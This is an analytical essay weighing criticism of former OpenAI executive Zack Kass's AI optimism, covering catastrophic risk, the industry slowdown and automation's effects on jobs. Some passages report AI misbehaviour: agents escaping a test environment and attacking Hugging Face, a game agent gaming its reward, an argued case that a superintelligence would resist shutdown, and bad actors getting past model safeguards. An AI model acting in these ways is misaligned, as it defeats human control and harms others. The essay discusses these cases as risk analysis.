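# Criticism of Zack Kass's AI optimism

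## Kass's case for AI and the criticism on record

Zack Kass is an American speaker and business adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and a former executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Next Renaissance* (2026), he argues that cheap machine intelligence will bring abundance, by which he means a future where AI makes most goods and services so cheap that everyone has enough. Many people have argued against this kind of AI optimism, but very few have argued against Kass specifically. Most of the objections that bear on his claims come from writers who were responding to someone else or to no one in particular.

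### Career

Kass studied history at Berkeley from 2005 and took a few computer science courses. His first job was at CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a San Francisco company that organised people to label training data for machine-learning systems. He says he started there assembling desks for $28 an hour and went on to build its go-to-market team, which handled sales and customer support. He is still proud of a 2010 project in which the company turned more than 100,000 text messages from survivors of the Haiti earthquake into maps for relief workers. In 2017 he moved to Lilt, a machine-translation company that came out of Stanford, and in 2021 to OpenAI, where he was one of the first hundred employees and head of go-to-market. He says he helped OpenAI's annual revenue grow from $1 million to $2 billion.

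He left OpenAI in 2023 and explained why that September in a magazine essay, *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution*. Since then he has been paid to advise companies and give talks. He says he has worked with leaders at more than 350 Fortune 1,000 companies. The University of Virginia, where he is an executive-in-residence, calls his views "techno-optimist". His career has been entirely commercial. Unlike most commentators, he has seen at close range what customers do with AI, but nothing in his record gives him special authority on whether researchers can control it.

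### The argument

Kass opens the book by claiming that human life has improved by nearly every measure in the past hundred years. Two decades ago, he writes, one person in four lived in extreme poverty, and fewer than one in ten does today. Literacy has risen from 70% to nearly 90% in forty years, and annual deaths have fallen from more than 17 per thousand people in 1900 to fewer than eight now. The sourcing is a little loose. The poverty figures in his endnote run from 1997 to 2017, and the series he cites on death rates starts in 1950, which leaves the 1900 figure without a source. Still, hardly anyone disputes the direction of these trends. Their implications for AI are much less clear, because data on past improvements can't reflect a danger that has not yet occurred.

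Kass blames psychology for the common belief that things are getting worse. Negativity bias makes people weigh threats more heavily than opportunities, because ancestors who ignored signs of danger might not have survived. Status quo bias makes them prefer what they know (his example is the American refusal to go metric). He also blames nostalgia, or "rosy retrospection", along with films about the end of the world and a news business that depends on disaster. Westmont's *The Next RenAIssance* describes a talk in June 2026 in which he told a conference in Santa Barbara, his home town, that people are "overexposed to negative information".

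This explains how people could be wrong but doesn't show that they are. The survey Kass relies on found that up to 70% of people in several rich countries expect their children to be worse off financially. A parent can believe that and also know that smallpox is gone. Kass seems to partly agree with such parents, because in the same June talk he complained that children may "have to work until they're 90" to afford their parents' house, and called for reform of housing, healthcare and education.

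The book takes its title from the Renaissance, which followed the Black Death. In the fourteenth century the plague killed nearly half the population of Europe, on top of famine and war, and many people thought they were living through the end of days. Kass credits the Renaissance to inventions such as the compass, the heavy plough and later the printing press, but he gives at least as much weight to the plague itself. With so many dead, the surviving peasants could demand higher wages or leave for the towns, and the towns grew rich. In McKinsey's interview series *Author Talks*, he said people at the time would have had good reason to believe the world was getting worse.

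The comparison is fine as encouragement, but as evidence it is only one case. Kass acknowledges that its benefits took generations to arrive, saying that nobody mass-produced Gutenberg's press until a century after the inventor's death. His introduction also doesn't address the problem that the plague raised wages by making workers scarce, while AI, if it does what he expects, will make what many workers sell far more plentiful.

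Kass calls this abundance "unmetered intelligence", meaning machine thinking so cheap that nobody needs to ration it. An announcement on the Santa Barbara news site Noozhawk describes it as "limitless cognitive power at near-zero cost", available like electricity. Kass told the podcast SuperDataScience that he had wanted to use the phrase as the book's title. AI prices have certainly fallen, consistent with his claim. A reader's notes on the Goodreads page for *The Next Renaissance* mention that the price of a million "processing units" fell from about $60 to about $4 within months. These units are presumably tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill.

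Kass's claim that cheap intelligence will make everything else cheap needs more support. He argues for it partly by analogy. In a 2025 talk to construction managers, he said that his audience's great-grandparents spent about 40% of their wages on food and that people in rich countries now spend about 10%. O'Rourke (2025) wrote up the talk for the company hosting it, in *Societal thresholds don't move when technological thresholds move too fast*. Kass expects AI-driven services to become more affordable in the same way. For healthcare, he describes a mechanism. He told the compliance publication GRIP in the spring of 2026 that doctors spend nearly twice as long on administration as on patients, and that AI could take over billing, documentation and insurance approvals while giving rural clinicians the diagnostic support of a specialist.

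In the same interview, GRIP's *Zack Kass on today's AI-driven renaissance*, he was more guarded than his reputation suggests. He called abundance "morally neutral" and said unmetered intelligence will not by itself make anyone wise or fulfilled. He also said that if the cost of living does not fall and cures for devastating diseases do not appear, people will reasonably conclude that AI "is not delivering value to the average person". This is close to a test of his thesis, but he set no deadline, which makes it hard for the thesis to fail.

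Kass's final claim is that society will decide how all this turns out. Before a talk in January 2026, he described two limits on any technology to the California radio station KCLU. The technological threshold is what a machine can do, and the societal threshold is what people want it to do or will allow. He adds in KCLU's *South Coast-based AI pioneer on now the tech is reshaping work, education* that people do not do things just because they can. He calls the difference between the two thresholds the adoption gap.

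His favourite illustration is the elevator. In 1854, as O'Rourke reports the story, Elisha Otis had a safety mechanism that stopped an elevator from falling. The machine worked, so it had met the technological threshold, and people still would not ride in it. Otis's company then put in a mirror, added music and stationed an operator inside, whom Kass describes as unnecessary to the machine and there only to give passengers "a sense of human agency". People got used to it. Kass thinks driverless cars are stuck at the same point, because humans forgive human failure and "have none for mechanical failure", meaning no tolerance. Some 50,000 Americans would die on the roads that year, he said, and yet autonomous vehicles polled at 25% approval. (By January 2026 his figures were 45,000 and 35%.)

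The history is shaky, since early elevators did need someone to work the controls. A bigger problem is that the elevator's engineering was finished and only passengers' fear remained, while anyone who doubts that AI is safe will reply that it still lacks the equivalent of the elevator's brake. Kass's book partly allows for this reply. Its second chapter covers conditions that AI has to meet before his renaissance can happen, including "alignment and safety", explainability, governance and access to resources. Those conditions tend to get less attention when he tells the elevator story in his talks.

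### The costs he lists

Anyone who calls Kass blind to risk has to get past his table of contents. Chapter 3 of the book is about costs, and he puts it ahead of the chapter on promise because, he writes, he is "obligated" to say how AI could "(and likely will)" compromise people's lives before he describes the good it may do. He lists five costs:

- misaligned superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend (the general name for this failure is misalignment)
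- empowered bad acting, or what criminals and other malicious people can do with the technology
- "idiocracy", the decay of thinking in people who let machines do it for them
- dehumanization, including the loss of real contact between people
- identity displacement, his term for losing the sense of self that was tied to a job, as distinct from losing the income

In Chapter 5, Kass raises further questions that he leaves open. They include the ecology problem, the lack of a single moral compass to which everyone would want AI aligned, and what he calls the distribution problem, which concerns who gets the gains. The last part of the book gives advice on living with all this, beginning with "Go Outside".

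Misaligned superintelligence is the first risk Kass lists in the book, but a Goodreads reviewer called Rishi, who liked the book, wishes he had spent longer on p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Rishi reports that Kass treats it as "somewhat of a distraction" from more immediate harms. Kass's slides for a 2026 keynote with the same title as the book leave out misaligned superintelligence, and list idiocracy, dehumanization, bad acting and identity displacement as the ways AI might complicate life. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that he told a business audience in September 2026 that the probability of catastrophe was "very low". He says far more about identity displacement, much of it drawn from conversations with striking longshoremen that he recounts in *The real cost of job automation isn't economic, it's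 identity* (2026).

### Criticism by name

The one piece of press criticism aimed directly at Kass predates the book. In early 2024, a few months after he left OpenAI, he told Business Insider that his new purpose was to be "the voice of the counter-narrative" to doom and gloom. He said AI would cause some discomfort in rich countries but would be "actually net good", and people there would end up working a lot less. In poorer countries, every child would have an AI-powered teacher. He had not met an insider he respected who denied that AI "could be the last technology humans ever invent", after which life would become more joyful, with less suffering, and people would explore other worlds and galaxies. He admitted more than once that this might sound naive, and that many insiders take a darker view of the risks than he does. Some think the danger outweighs any benefit, but Kass disagreed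 because he saw no "evidence to suggest that AI will want to kill us all".

Noor Al-Sibai, a staff writer at the technology news site Futurism, answered him in a short, sarcastic article, *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*. She called Kass "something of a self-appointed PR agent for the algorithms" and compared him to a preacher, but she also made two serious arguments. First, she wrote, if AI has already cut into jobs in the developed world, it is not clear what children in poorer countries would do with the advanced educations those AI teachers give them. Second, she thought it "fair enough" to say that nobody has evidence of AI wanting to kill everyone, but there was not much evidence for an AI teacher for every poor child either.

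The point about proof is the stronger of the two, and it applies to much of what Kass says. He asks for evidence of bad outcomes but accepts good ones as long as they are possible. The point about schooling identifies a tension between his predictions of less work and more education, though it depends on the assumption that education matters mainly as a route to a job. Kass would deny that. He told his Santa Barbara audience in June 2026 that students should pick a subject they love to find out what mastery feels like, and that the ability to acquire new skills would define the next generation. That may be good advice for an American undergraduate, but it leaves open how a well-taught child in a poor country will earn a living if machines do the work that education used to lead to.

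Reviewers of Kass's book, *The Next Renaissance*, have been kinder. Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine, calls it "guardedly optimistic" and Kass "forthright" about some of the risks. The reviewer mentions the electricity and water that AI consumes, its dependence on a single Dutch manufacturer for an essential tool, and the threat to clerical and service jobs. The review is good evidence against the cruder charge that Kass sees no downside, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk, which the reviewer does not discuss.

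Readers on Goodreads mostly agree with Kirkus. Of 204 ratings, 157 gave the book four or five stars and none gave it one, but this is a friendly sample, since several reviewers had come to the book after hearing Kass speak. One wrote that Kass welcomes "healthy skepticism" and avoids "rampant boosterism". A reader in June 2026 found the book too focused on the positives, with too little on the danger of launching AI without guardrails and on the environmental cost of data centres. Another, Rishi, thought that Kass had stretched a true observation about some workers' identities into a claim about everybody. The harshest reviewer, writing in March, advises people to look for a book by someone "whose main job" is not "selling AI consulting", and was also annoyed that ChatGPT had done so much of the writing. According to another reader's summary, Kass admits this in his epilogue, where he describes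 rewriting nearly the whole manuscript with an editor and an AI system in the last ten days before the deadline. Several readers noticed passages that appear twice.

Local coverage adds no opposition. On 20 January 2026, Kass spoke for nearly two hours at the Granada Theatre in Santa Barbara to a sold-out crowd, which Mark Sylvester, co-founder of a local AI consultancy, put at 1,500. In *The Florence of the Next Renaissance*, Sylvester enthusiastically took up Kass's suggestion that the city could play that role. Pacific Coast Business Times' *Santa Barbara native and former OpenAI alum Zack Kass embraces the future* (2026) cites polls showing that most Americans worry about AI, then presents Kass's views and quotes nobody who disagrees with him. Kass told the audience that he was speaking "on behalf of the industry", which he said had done a bad job of explaining itself.

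Only one short article and a handful of reader reviews criticize Kass by name, and the well-known writers on AI risk apparently have not. That might be because he publishes no research and proposes no policy detailed enough to attack, or because his audiences are mostly business people. The lack of criticism does not imply agreement. Al-Sibai and the unhappy readers touch on three objections that others have made at much greater length to AI optimism in general. The first is that Kass underweights catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, whether through misalignment or misuse. The second is that he underweights distributional risk, the chance that AI raises total wealth while leaving some groups worse off. The third is that his optimism is boosterism, the promotion of a technology beyond its real benefits, and that companies pay him to be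 hopeful.

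## Whether he underweights catastrophic risk

Kass's view of catastrophic risk has moved since he left OpenAI, though not steadily in one direction. In early 2024 he saw no evidence that AI would want to kill everyone. By the end of that year he had a better account of the problem. In Fast Company's *An ex-OpenAI exec and futurist talks about AI in 2025 and beyond*, he divided existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) into alignment, the problem of making a machine care about the unintended consequences of what it does, and bad actors. He worried about what he calls the low-resource bad actor, a person or small group that technology enables to do harm once possible only for states. He didn't worry about North Korea, because he thought it already had plenty of ways to do harm and the world kept getting better at managing hostile states.

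That became his main fear. In *Ex-OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Digital Disruption, he told the host, Geoff Nielson, that this threat "has never been more terrifying". His example was Ukraine's drone attack inside Russia that June, which he thought a much smaller group could now copy. When GRIP asked him in the spring of 2026 about an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than human experts, he said the risk "isn't going to stop multiplying".

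He has been more dismissive of the idea that AI itself might be the danger. On the podcast Young and Profiting in 2026, he said he didn't think AI would kill everyone and that the argument had "no real scientific basis". Gartner (2026) advertised his 15 September keynote at its conference on Australia's Gold Coast as countering "the conventional dystopian narrative of AI". In the keynote, he called the probability of catastrophe very low and asked the audience not to "buy into the hysteria". But according to Information Age, he also said that coordinated safety efforts were needed now and that misaligned AI had turned out to carry more risk than the labs expected.

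These statements are compatible, since a risk can grow and still be very low. But if the labs have had to revise their view of the danger upwards, it would help to know how far Kass has revised his.

### The case for worry

The people who make the opposite case have not been responding to Kass. The best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The "it" is superintelligence. The book starts from the fact that developers train an AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they can't be sure what it will pursue in situations unlike its training. The book argues that a system much smarter than people, with goals even slightly wrong, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching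 it off, because both help with almost any goal. People would die because they were in the way, and developers couldn't try again because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because the thesis depends on questions that are still open. That seems right, since someone can accept that training produces odd goals and still expect developers to notice and fix them while the systems are weak.

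But one can find "very low" too confident without accepting the whole book. On 8 September 2026, a week before Kass's keynote, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). In October, former insiders told a New York City Council hearing that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

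Insiders' beliefs are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Insiders read the same things and talk to each other, so they could all be wrong together. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Franzen isn't persuaded either and, like Kass, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Still, the disagreement matters for Kass in particular because audiences hear him as a former insider too, although he sold these companies' products while Coxon and Hubinger did research.

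### "Humanity has always recovered"

Kass usually answers fears of catastrophe by pointing to history. He told Nielson that humans have persisted through many terrible events and that even a nuclear war would probably not wipe out the species. He said it would set people "way back", but they would learn from it and there would never be another. In 2026 he made a similar case to the investor Eric Jorgenson in *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, saying that people do regress but usually fix things, and are getting faster at it. He likes to ask audiences what day they would rather be born, and finds that hardly anyone can name a better one than today.

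A record of survival is subject to a selection effect, because only survivors can look back on one. If a thousand inhabited planets had each run a 50% risk of extinction over the past century, about 500 would still have historians, and all of them could truthfully write that their species had always survived. If the risk had been 1%, historians on about 990 planets could write the same thing. A historian therefore couldn't tell from the record alone which risk their planet had faced. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own survival is evidence of a safer world. Even if it is, it favours the lower risk here by only about two to one. A longer record would be stronger evidence, but humanity has lived with powerful AI for only a few years.

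The historical record is more informative about smaller disasters, such as a plague that kills half of Europe, because survivors can write about them. Kass's argument is stronger for these cases. But a war that "set us way back" could kill billions of people, and it is little comfort that some would survive to learn from it. His question about birthdays has a similar weakness. The answer shows that life has improved up to now, but someone born shortly before a catastrophe could give the same answer.

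Nielson raised a related worry with Kass in 2025. He said he saw "almost" a fallacy in the view that mankind will always overcome its challenges because it always has. He asked whether technology might get so far beyond human control that one mistake would have much faster and larger consequences. "The answer is yes," Kass said. He then turned to low-resource bad actors, so he conceded the point for misuse but never returned to misalignment. The concession didn't change his case much, since he cited the same history to Jorgenson the following year.

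### AI doesn't need to want to kill anyone

Kass's 2024 remark targeted a claim that few risk researchers make. They worry mostly about machines that do harm while pursuing some other goal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who calls himself both a technology optimist and "deeply afraid", gives an example from his time at OpenAI in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, researchers were training a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarding it for its score. The program learned to drive through a high-scoring barrel, turn hard, bounce off some walls, catch fire and hit the barrel again. It repeated this indefinitely and never finished the race. The crashes were a side effect of pursuing points, which the program's designers had used as a stand-in for winning.

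Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because developers train them on a reward that only roughly corresponds to being helpful. The burning boat was in a video game and hurt nobody, and a failure like that is far from causing extinction.

The events of July 2026 were more serious. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Millar (2026) writes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that the agents had coordinated over several months and called themselves a "collective".

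The agents got out of their makers' control and attacked another company, yet nothing in Millar's account suggests that they wanted to kill anyone. "Does it want to kill us?" is therefore the wrong test. The break-in at the software company was well short of a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

Kass knows this, having told Fast Company that the real risk was not a machine that wakes up one day and decides to kill everyone. That makes his later remark about "no real scientific basis" hard to understand. Researchers have good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue aims nobody intended. But they have no reliable way to turn it into a probability of extinction, which counts against a confident estimate of "very low" as much as a confident estimate of 10%.

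### What "very low" leaves out

Kass has not said what probability he means by "very low". Gioino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk is either at the New York hearing. But calling the risk "very low" doesn't show that people worry too much, because how much to worry depends on the probability multiplied by the number of deaths.

Even a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people would amount to 80 million expected deaths. Kass cites the 1.3 million people who die on the world's roads each year when he complains about public resistance to driverless cars, and 80 million is about 60 years of those deaths. He thinks people let a vivid fear of machines outweigh a large statistical toll, so he can't easily reject the same kind of calculation here. But the 1% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the risk, and almost any guess can look decisive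 when multiplied by 8 billion.

The same arithmetic can also support Kass's position. If AI will save lives, slowing it down will lead to deaths it could have prevented. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument in October, that the benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how much risk it would remove, which could be small even if the total risk is large.

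Say that a year's delay costs 1.3 million lives, as it would if AI could end road deaths and did nothing else. The delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1.3 million divided by 8 billion. That is about 0.016 percentage points, or one chance in roughly 6,000. How demanding this is depends on the size of the risk to begin with:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove to break even |
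|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.16% |
| 1% | about 1.6% |
| 0.1% | about 16% |
| 0.01% | more than all of it, so the delay can't pay |

On these assumptions, Kass is right that a delay would not be worth it if by "very low" he means one in 10,000. But if he means one in 100, a delay that removed a sixtieth of the risk would be worth it.

Delay could lead to far more than 1.3 million deaths, especially if Kass is right about cures for disease. But fewer than eight people in a thousand die worldwide each year, so even if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, it would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. This calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. However, a delay might not reduce the risk at all, because developers could waste the time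 or less careful rivals could use it to catch up. This is the best argument available to Kass, stronger than his appeal to history, but to make it he would need to estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk.

### The slowdown and the "cartel"

By the time Kass spoke on the Gold Coast, the labs were asking for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that weekend calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Millar, he argued that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that current systems are already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage and lack only the capability. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI then revealed it had been working on safety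 with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

Rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Kass saw this as self-interested, telling the conference that the big AI companies "want to pass cartel-like policy" and are after regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competition. He was thinking especially of open-source models, which anyone can download, alter and run, and he promised that OpenAI and Anthropic would start telling people such models were bad. He still expected the labs to coordinate on safety, partly because they are so unpopular that they "need a win".

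Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI firm Cohere, also called the big labs a cartel, though he has an interest as their competitor. Information Age also quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting.

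This is a fair warning about the remedy but very weak evidence about the danger, because a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. Some of the people most afraid of AI don't trust the labs with it either. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and treats that as a separate worry from extinction. An essay about how AI might go wrong, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), warns against safety measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a few, but supports narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

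Kass also wants safety coordination, which requires rivals to agree. On the Gold Coast he said only that this was a very hard problem. He gave a better answer in 2024, when he told Fast Company that he supported regulation and suggested international standards for every model, with penalties for companies that use models that fall short. Someone would still have to write those standards, but public standards would at least be harder to turn into a cartel than a private agreement.

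His enthusiasm for open models is harder to reconcile with his fear of low-resource bad actors. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Millar mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described bad actors repeatedly getting past its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the development of bioweapons. That supports Kass's fear, but it happened with safeguards in place, and someone who can alter a model can try to remove them.

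### Punishment and institutions

Kass's answer is to punish misuse of AI harshly but leave its makers fairly free. On Young and Profiting he compared AI to chemicals, arguing that nobody will experiment if the law holds manufacturers responsible for what users do. He has also compared it to the mail, which he says the United States protected by making mail theft a felony. He told GRIP that society can respond in two ways, with better defensive technology and with "exceptional punishment". His model is a Florida law that he says provides for up to 25 years in prison for trying to use technology to steal from an elderly person. He argued that the state should "make the math stop working" for bad actors, since most of them weigh risks and rewards.

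Harsh sentences could well help deter fraud, but they do much less to prevent catastrophe. A person who expects to die in an attack doesn't fear prison, and punishing someone after an engineered pandemic comes too late for the victims. Harsh sentences don't address misalignment at all, because there may be no criminal to deter.

Kass half admits the first problem. He told Nielson that 4% of the population are psychopaths and that another 4 or 5% break the rules because crime pays. Stiffer penalties could deal with the second group, but of the first he said, "honestly, I don't know what to do". He then praised Japan, where he said people who show signs of psychopathy get a warning and are institutionalized if they keep behaving antisocially. He said Japan institutionalizes 200 of every 100,000 people, compared with two in the United States. He also suggested editing psychopathy out of the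 gene pool, which he described as one of his "crazy hot takes".

The numbers don't support the policy. If 4% of people are psychopaths, in Japan as elsewhere, that is 4,000 in every 100,000. Even if all 200 people per 100,000 in Japan's institutions were psychopaths, which is absurd, another 3,800 would still be free, so something else must explain why the streets are safe. The comparison also ignores prisons, where the United States holds a far larger share of its people than Japan does.

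Finding the dangerous people in advance would be worse. A test for psychopathy that was right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't, would correctly flag 3,600 psychopaths among 100,000 people. It would also wrongly flag 9,600 others, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be false alarms. Requiring antisocial behaviour before confining anyone would reduce the errors, but someone would have to decide which behaviour counts.

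Nielson questioned who makes that decision. The strongest backlash he had heard came from people worried about human fallibility and racial bias, and he asked whether such a system could create "a hellscape based on specific demographics". Kass replied that the courts are already broken and biased, and that judges often can't or won't explain their decisions, while machines could at least make the reasons visible. He said he wasn't proposing to automate criminal courts, though he thought AI could handle small claims. But a bias still harms people even when it is visible, and Kass had told Fast Company that plenty in a model "cannot be explained".

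He conceded that none of this solves the problem of people convicted on circumstantial or unlucky evidence. He had no answer to that "except that's bad", and said he would accept it to get the bad actors out of society. That is easy to accept for someone who doesn't expect to be convicted that way. He would also give wider powers of confinement to American politicians, whom he described on Young and Profiting as a "geriatric group of parasites".

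## Jobs and who receives the gains

Kass has a stronger case on jobs than on extinction, because much of automation's long record supports him. He writes that textile mills wiped out the weavers' craft but made clothing cheap, and that movable type put scribes out of work but helped millions learn to read. Many people have ancestors who lost work to machines, yet few would undo that automation. Kass told McKinsey that when people want something better, faster or cheaper, they are usually asking for someone else's job to disappear.

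Kass calls the fear that automation leads to starvation a "red herring". He expects people to find more work, including kinds nobody can picture yet. He worries instead about identity displacement, and thinks people may feel worse off even with "more and better food on the table". If life still seems expensive, he blames government, arguing that bad policy has raised the price of housing, healthcare and education, and that laws protecting some jobs from automation make everyone else pay.

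Few economists would dispute the long-run part of Kass's argument. Economists disagree about whether and how quickly the gains reach the people who lose out, and whether AI will have the same effects as earlier machines. The labour economists who have pressed these questions were writing about automation in general, not about Kass.

### The longshoremen

Kass's main evidence for identity displacement is the October 2024 strike in which about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. He writes that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, "weren't asking for higher wages" but for a guarantee that their jobs would continue to exist. "It was not an economic issue," he told his Santa Barbara audience, according to Pacific Coast Business Times.

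The union wanted to raise top pay from $39 an hour to $69, an increase of 77%. Boston City Council's *Council Stands in Support of International Longshoremen's Association* lists its demands as $5 an hour more in each of the next six years and a ban on automated cranes and gates. The employers had offered nearly 50%, and Maritime Professional's *East Coast Port Strike Ends* (2024) reports that the two sides settled on about 62%, which brings top pay to $63. The strikers went back to work once the raise was agreed, while automation was, in ZNetwork's words, "still on the table".

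Kass is right that automation mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that the October truce depended on a deal over automation by 15 January, because the union feared that machines, especially semi-automated cranes, would replace its members. Talks broke off in November, but the two sides settled shortly before the deadline. Jacobin's *What the Longshore Union Deal Means for Workers* (2025) reports that the final contract kept the raise and expanded the existing protections against automation. But wanting to keep a job that will pay $63 an hour is an economic motive. In Labor Notes' *Port Strike Ends, Workers Win $24 Wage Increase* (2024), a mechanic on the New Jersey picket line said that dockworkers in California had already lost jobs to machines, and "we are trying to prevent that from happening to us."

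Kass's interviews only weakly support his conclusion. He approached dozens of union members, and seven men agreed to talk off the record. Five thought they could find gainful employment outside the union, four said community was the most important part of the job, and five wanted a relative to join. He doesn't report asking what the other jobs would pay. A man who could get $25 an hour in a warehouse is employable but would still take a big pay cut. He might want his son on the docks for the comradeship, or because few jobs pay as well without a degree.

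The picket signs read "Automation Hurts Families" and "Robots Don't Pay Taxes". Kass said on stage that they might as well have read "this is my identity". He also told the audience that he had asked the longshoremen who would benefit economically from automated ports, and that they reflexively answered "capitalists". The published book excerpt includes the question but replaces their answer with his own, that everyone would.

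People who lose a long-held job often lose income for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the early 1980s. These workers' long-term losses averaged 25% of earnings a year. People can lose a sense of purpose along with their wages, but Kass may overstate how common this identity displacement is. He cites a 2023 Pew survey in which, he says, 51% of Americans called their job central to their identity. Pew found that year that 39% of workers called their job extremely or very important to who they are. The 51% matches a 2016 survey in which Pew asked whether a job gave people a sense of identity at all.

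### "Everyone would benefit economically"

Automation can make society richer without benefiting everyone. Suppose that automating a port costs 1,000 workers $50,000 a year each and saves 10 million shoppers $10 a year each. The workers lose $50 million and the shoppers gain $100 million, so society is $50 million richer. But a dockworker who is also one of the shoppers gets his $10 and ends the year $49,990 poorer.

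Compensation could make it true. A charge of $5 on each shopper would raise $50 million, enough to repay the workers in full and leave everyone else $5 ahead. But installing a faster crane doesn't mean anyone will impose that charge. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could afford to compensate the losers, and a Pareto improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Kass has good evidence that automation is usually a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but he talks as if he had shown that it is a Pareto improvement. The example also assumes that the savings reach shoppers. A port owner with little competition could keep much of the money, and such owners may be who the longshoremen meant by "capitalists".

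The dockworkers already have something like this charge. Since 1960 they have received "container royalties", payments on containerised cargo that began as compensation for work lost to containers, and the 2025 contract increased them. They got this because they can stop a large share of the country's trade, which gives them leverage that call-centre workers lack. The dockworkers' leader, Harold Daggett, reminded television viewers of that power during the strike.

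Kass's argument about ancestors has a similar gap, because a descendant's higher standard of living doesn't repay the person who lost the job. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. Wages then caught up, rising 123% between 1840 and 1900. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, put the early wage growth higher. But on Allen's figures, a labourer who was 20 in 1800 was 60 before pay began to keep up with productivity. The weavers, Kass's first example of harmless automation, did much worse, and the earnings of those who kept working handlooms fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century.

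In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, use this history to argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. They say wages rose after 1840 because newer industries such as the railways created tasks that needed people, and because workers gained unions and the vote, which helped them claim a share of the gains. A technology that only replaces people, and does the job barely better than they did, can destroy jobs without producing much wealth to share.

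Their proposals overlap with Kass's more than one might expect. City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* describes a report they wrote with David Autor that favours looser licensing laws, so that less credentialed workers can use AI to do more. They also propose grants to develop technology that helps workers. Governments would find it hard to choose what to fund, since it is difficult to know in advance which inventions will create jobs. But Kass can't easily reject the idea that governments should help ordinary people benefit from technology, because he makes a similar point about China. On Young and Profiting he said Chinese people like AI because their government made "very, very explicit efforts" to spread the value of electricity and the internet to the average person. He also said that Americans in the Rust Belt have reason to distrust technology that passed them by.

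### What the plague did for wages

Kass's own historical analogy supports him even less here. The peasants who survived the Black Death gained because there were about half as many people to work the same land, which made them, as Kass puts it, "highly sought after".

For anyone whose work AI can do, the effect is the opposite, as if many new workers had arrived who would accept very little pay. A closer medieval comparison would be a lord who finds a way to farm without peasants. He would have more grain, and his peasants would have nothing to bargain with.

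The analogy might still hold for work that AI needs but can't do. If machines make medical diagnosis cheap, more people may seek treatment, and nurses could become scarce. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports another reason for hope, that most jobs won't be worth automating even if artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do whatever a person's mind can) arrives. That would do more to protect employment than to protect pay. If a machine could do a receptionist's work for $12 an hour, an employer would have little reason to pay a person $20, even if nobody installs the machine.

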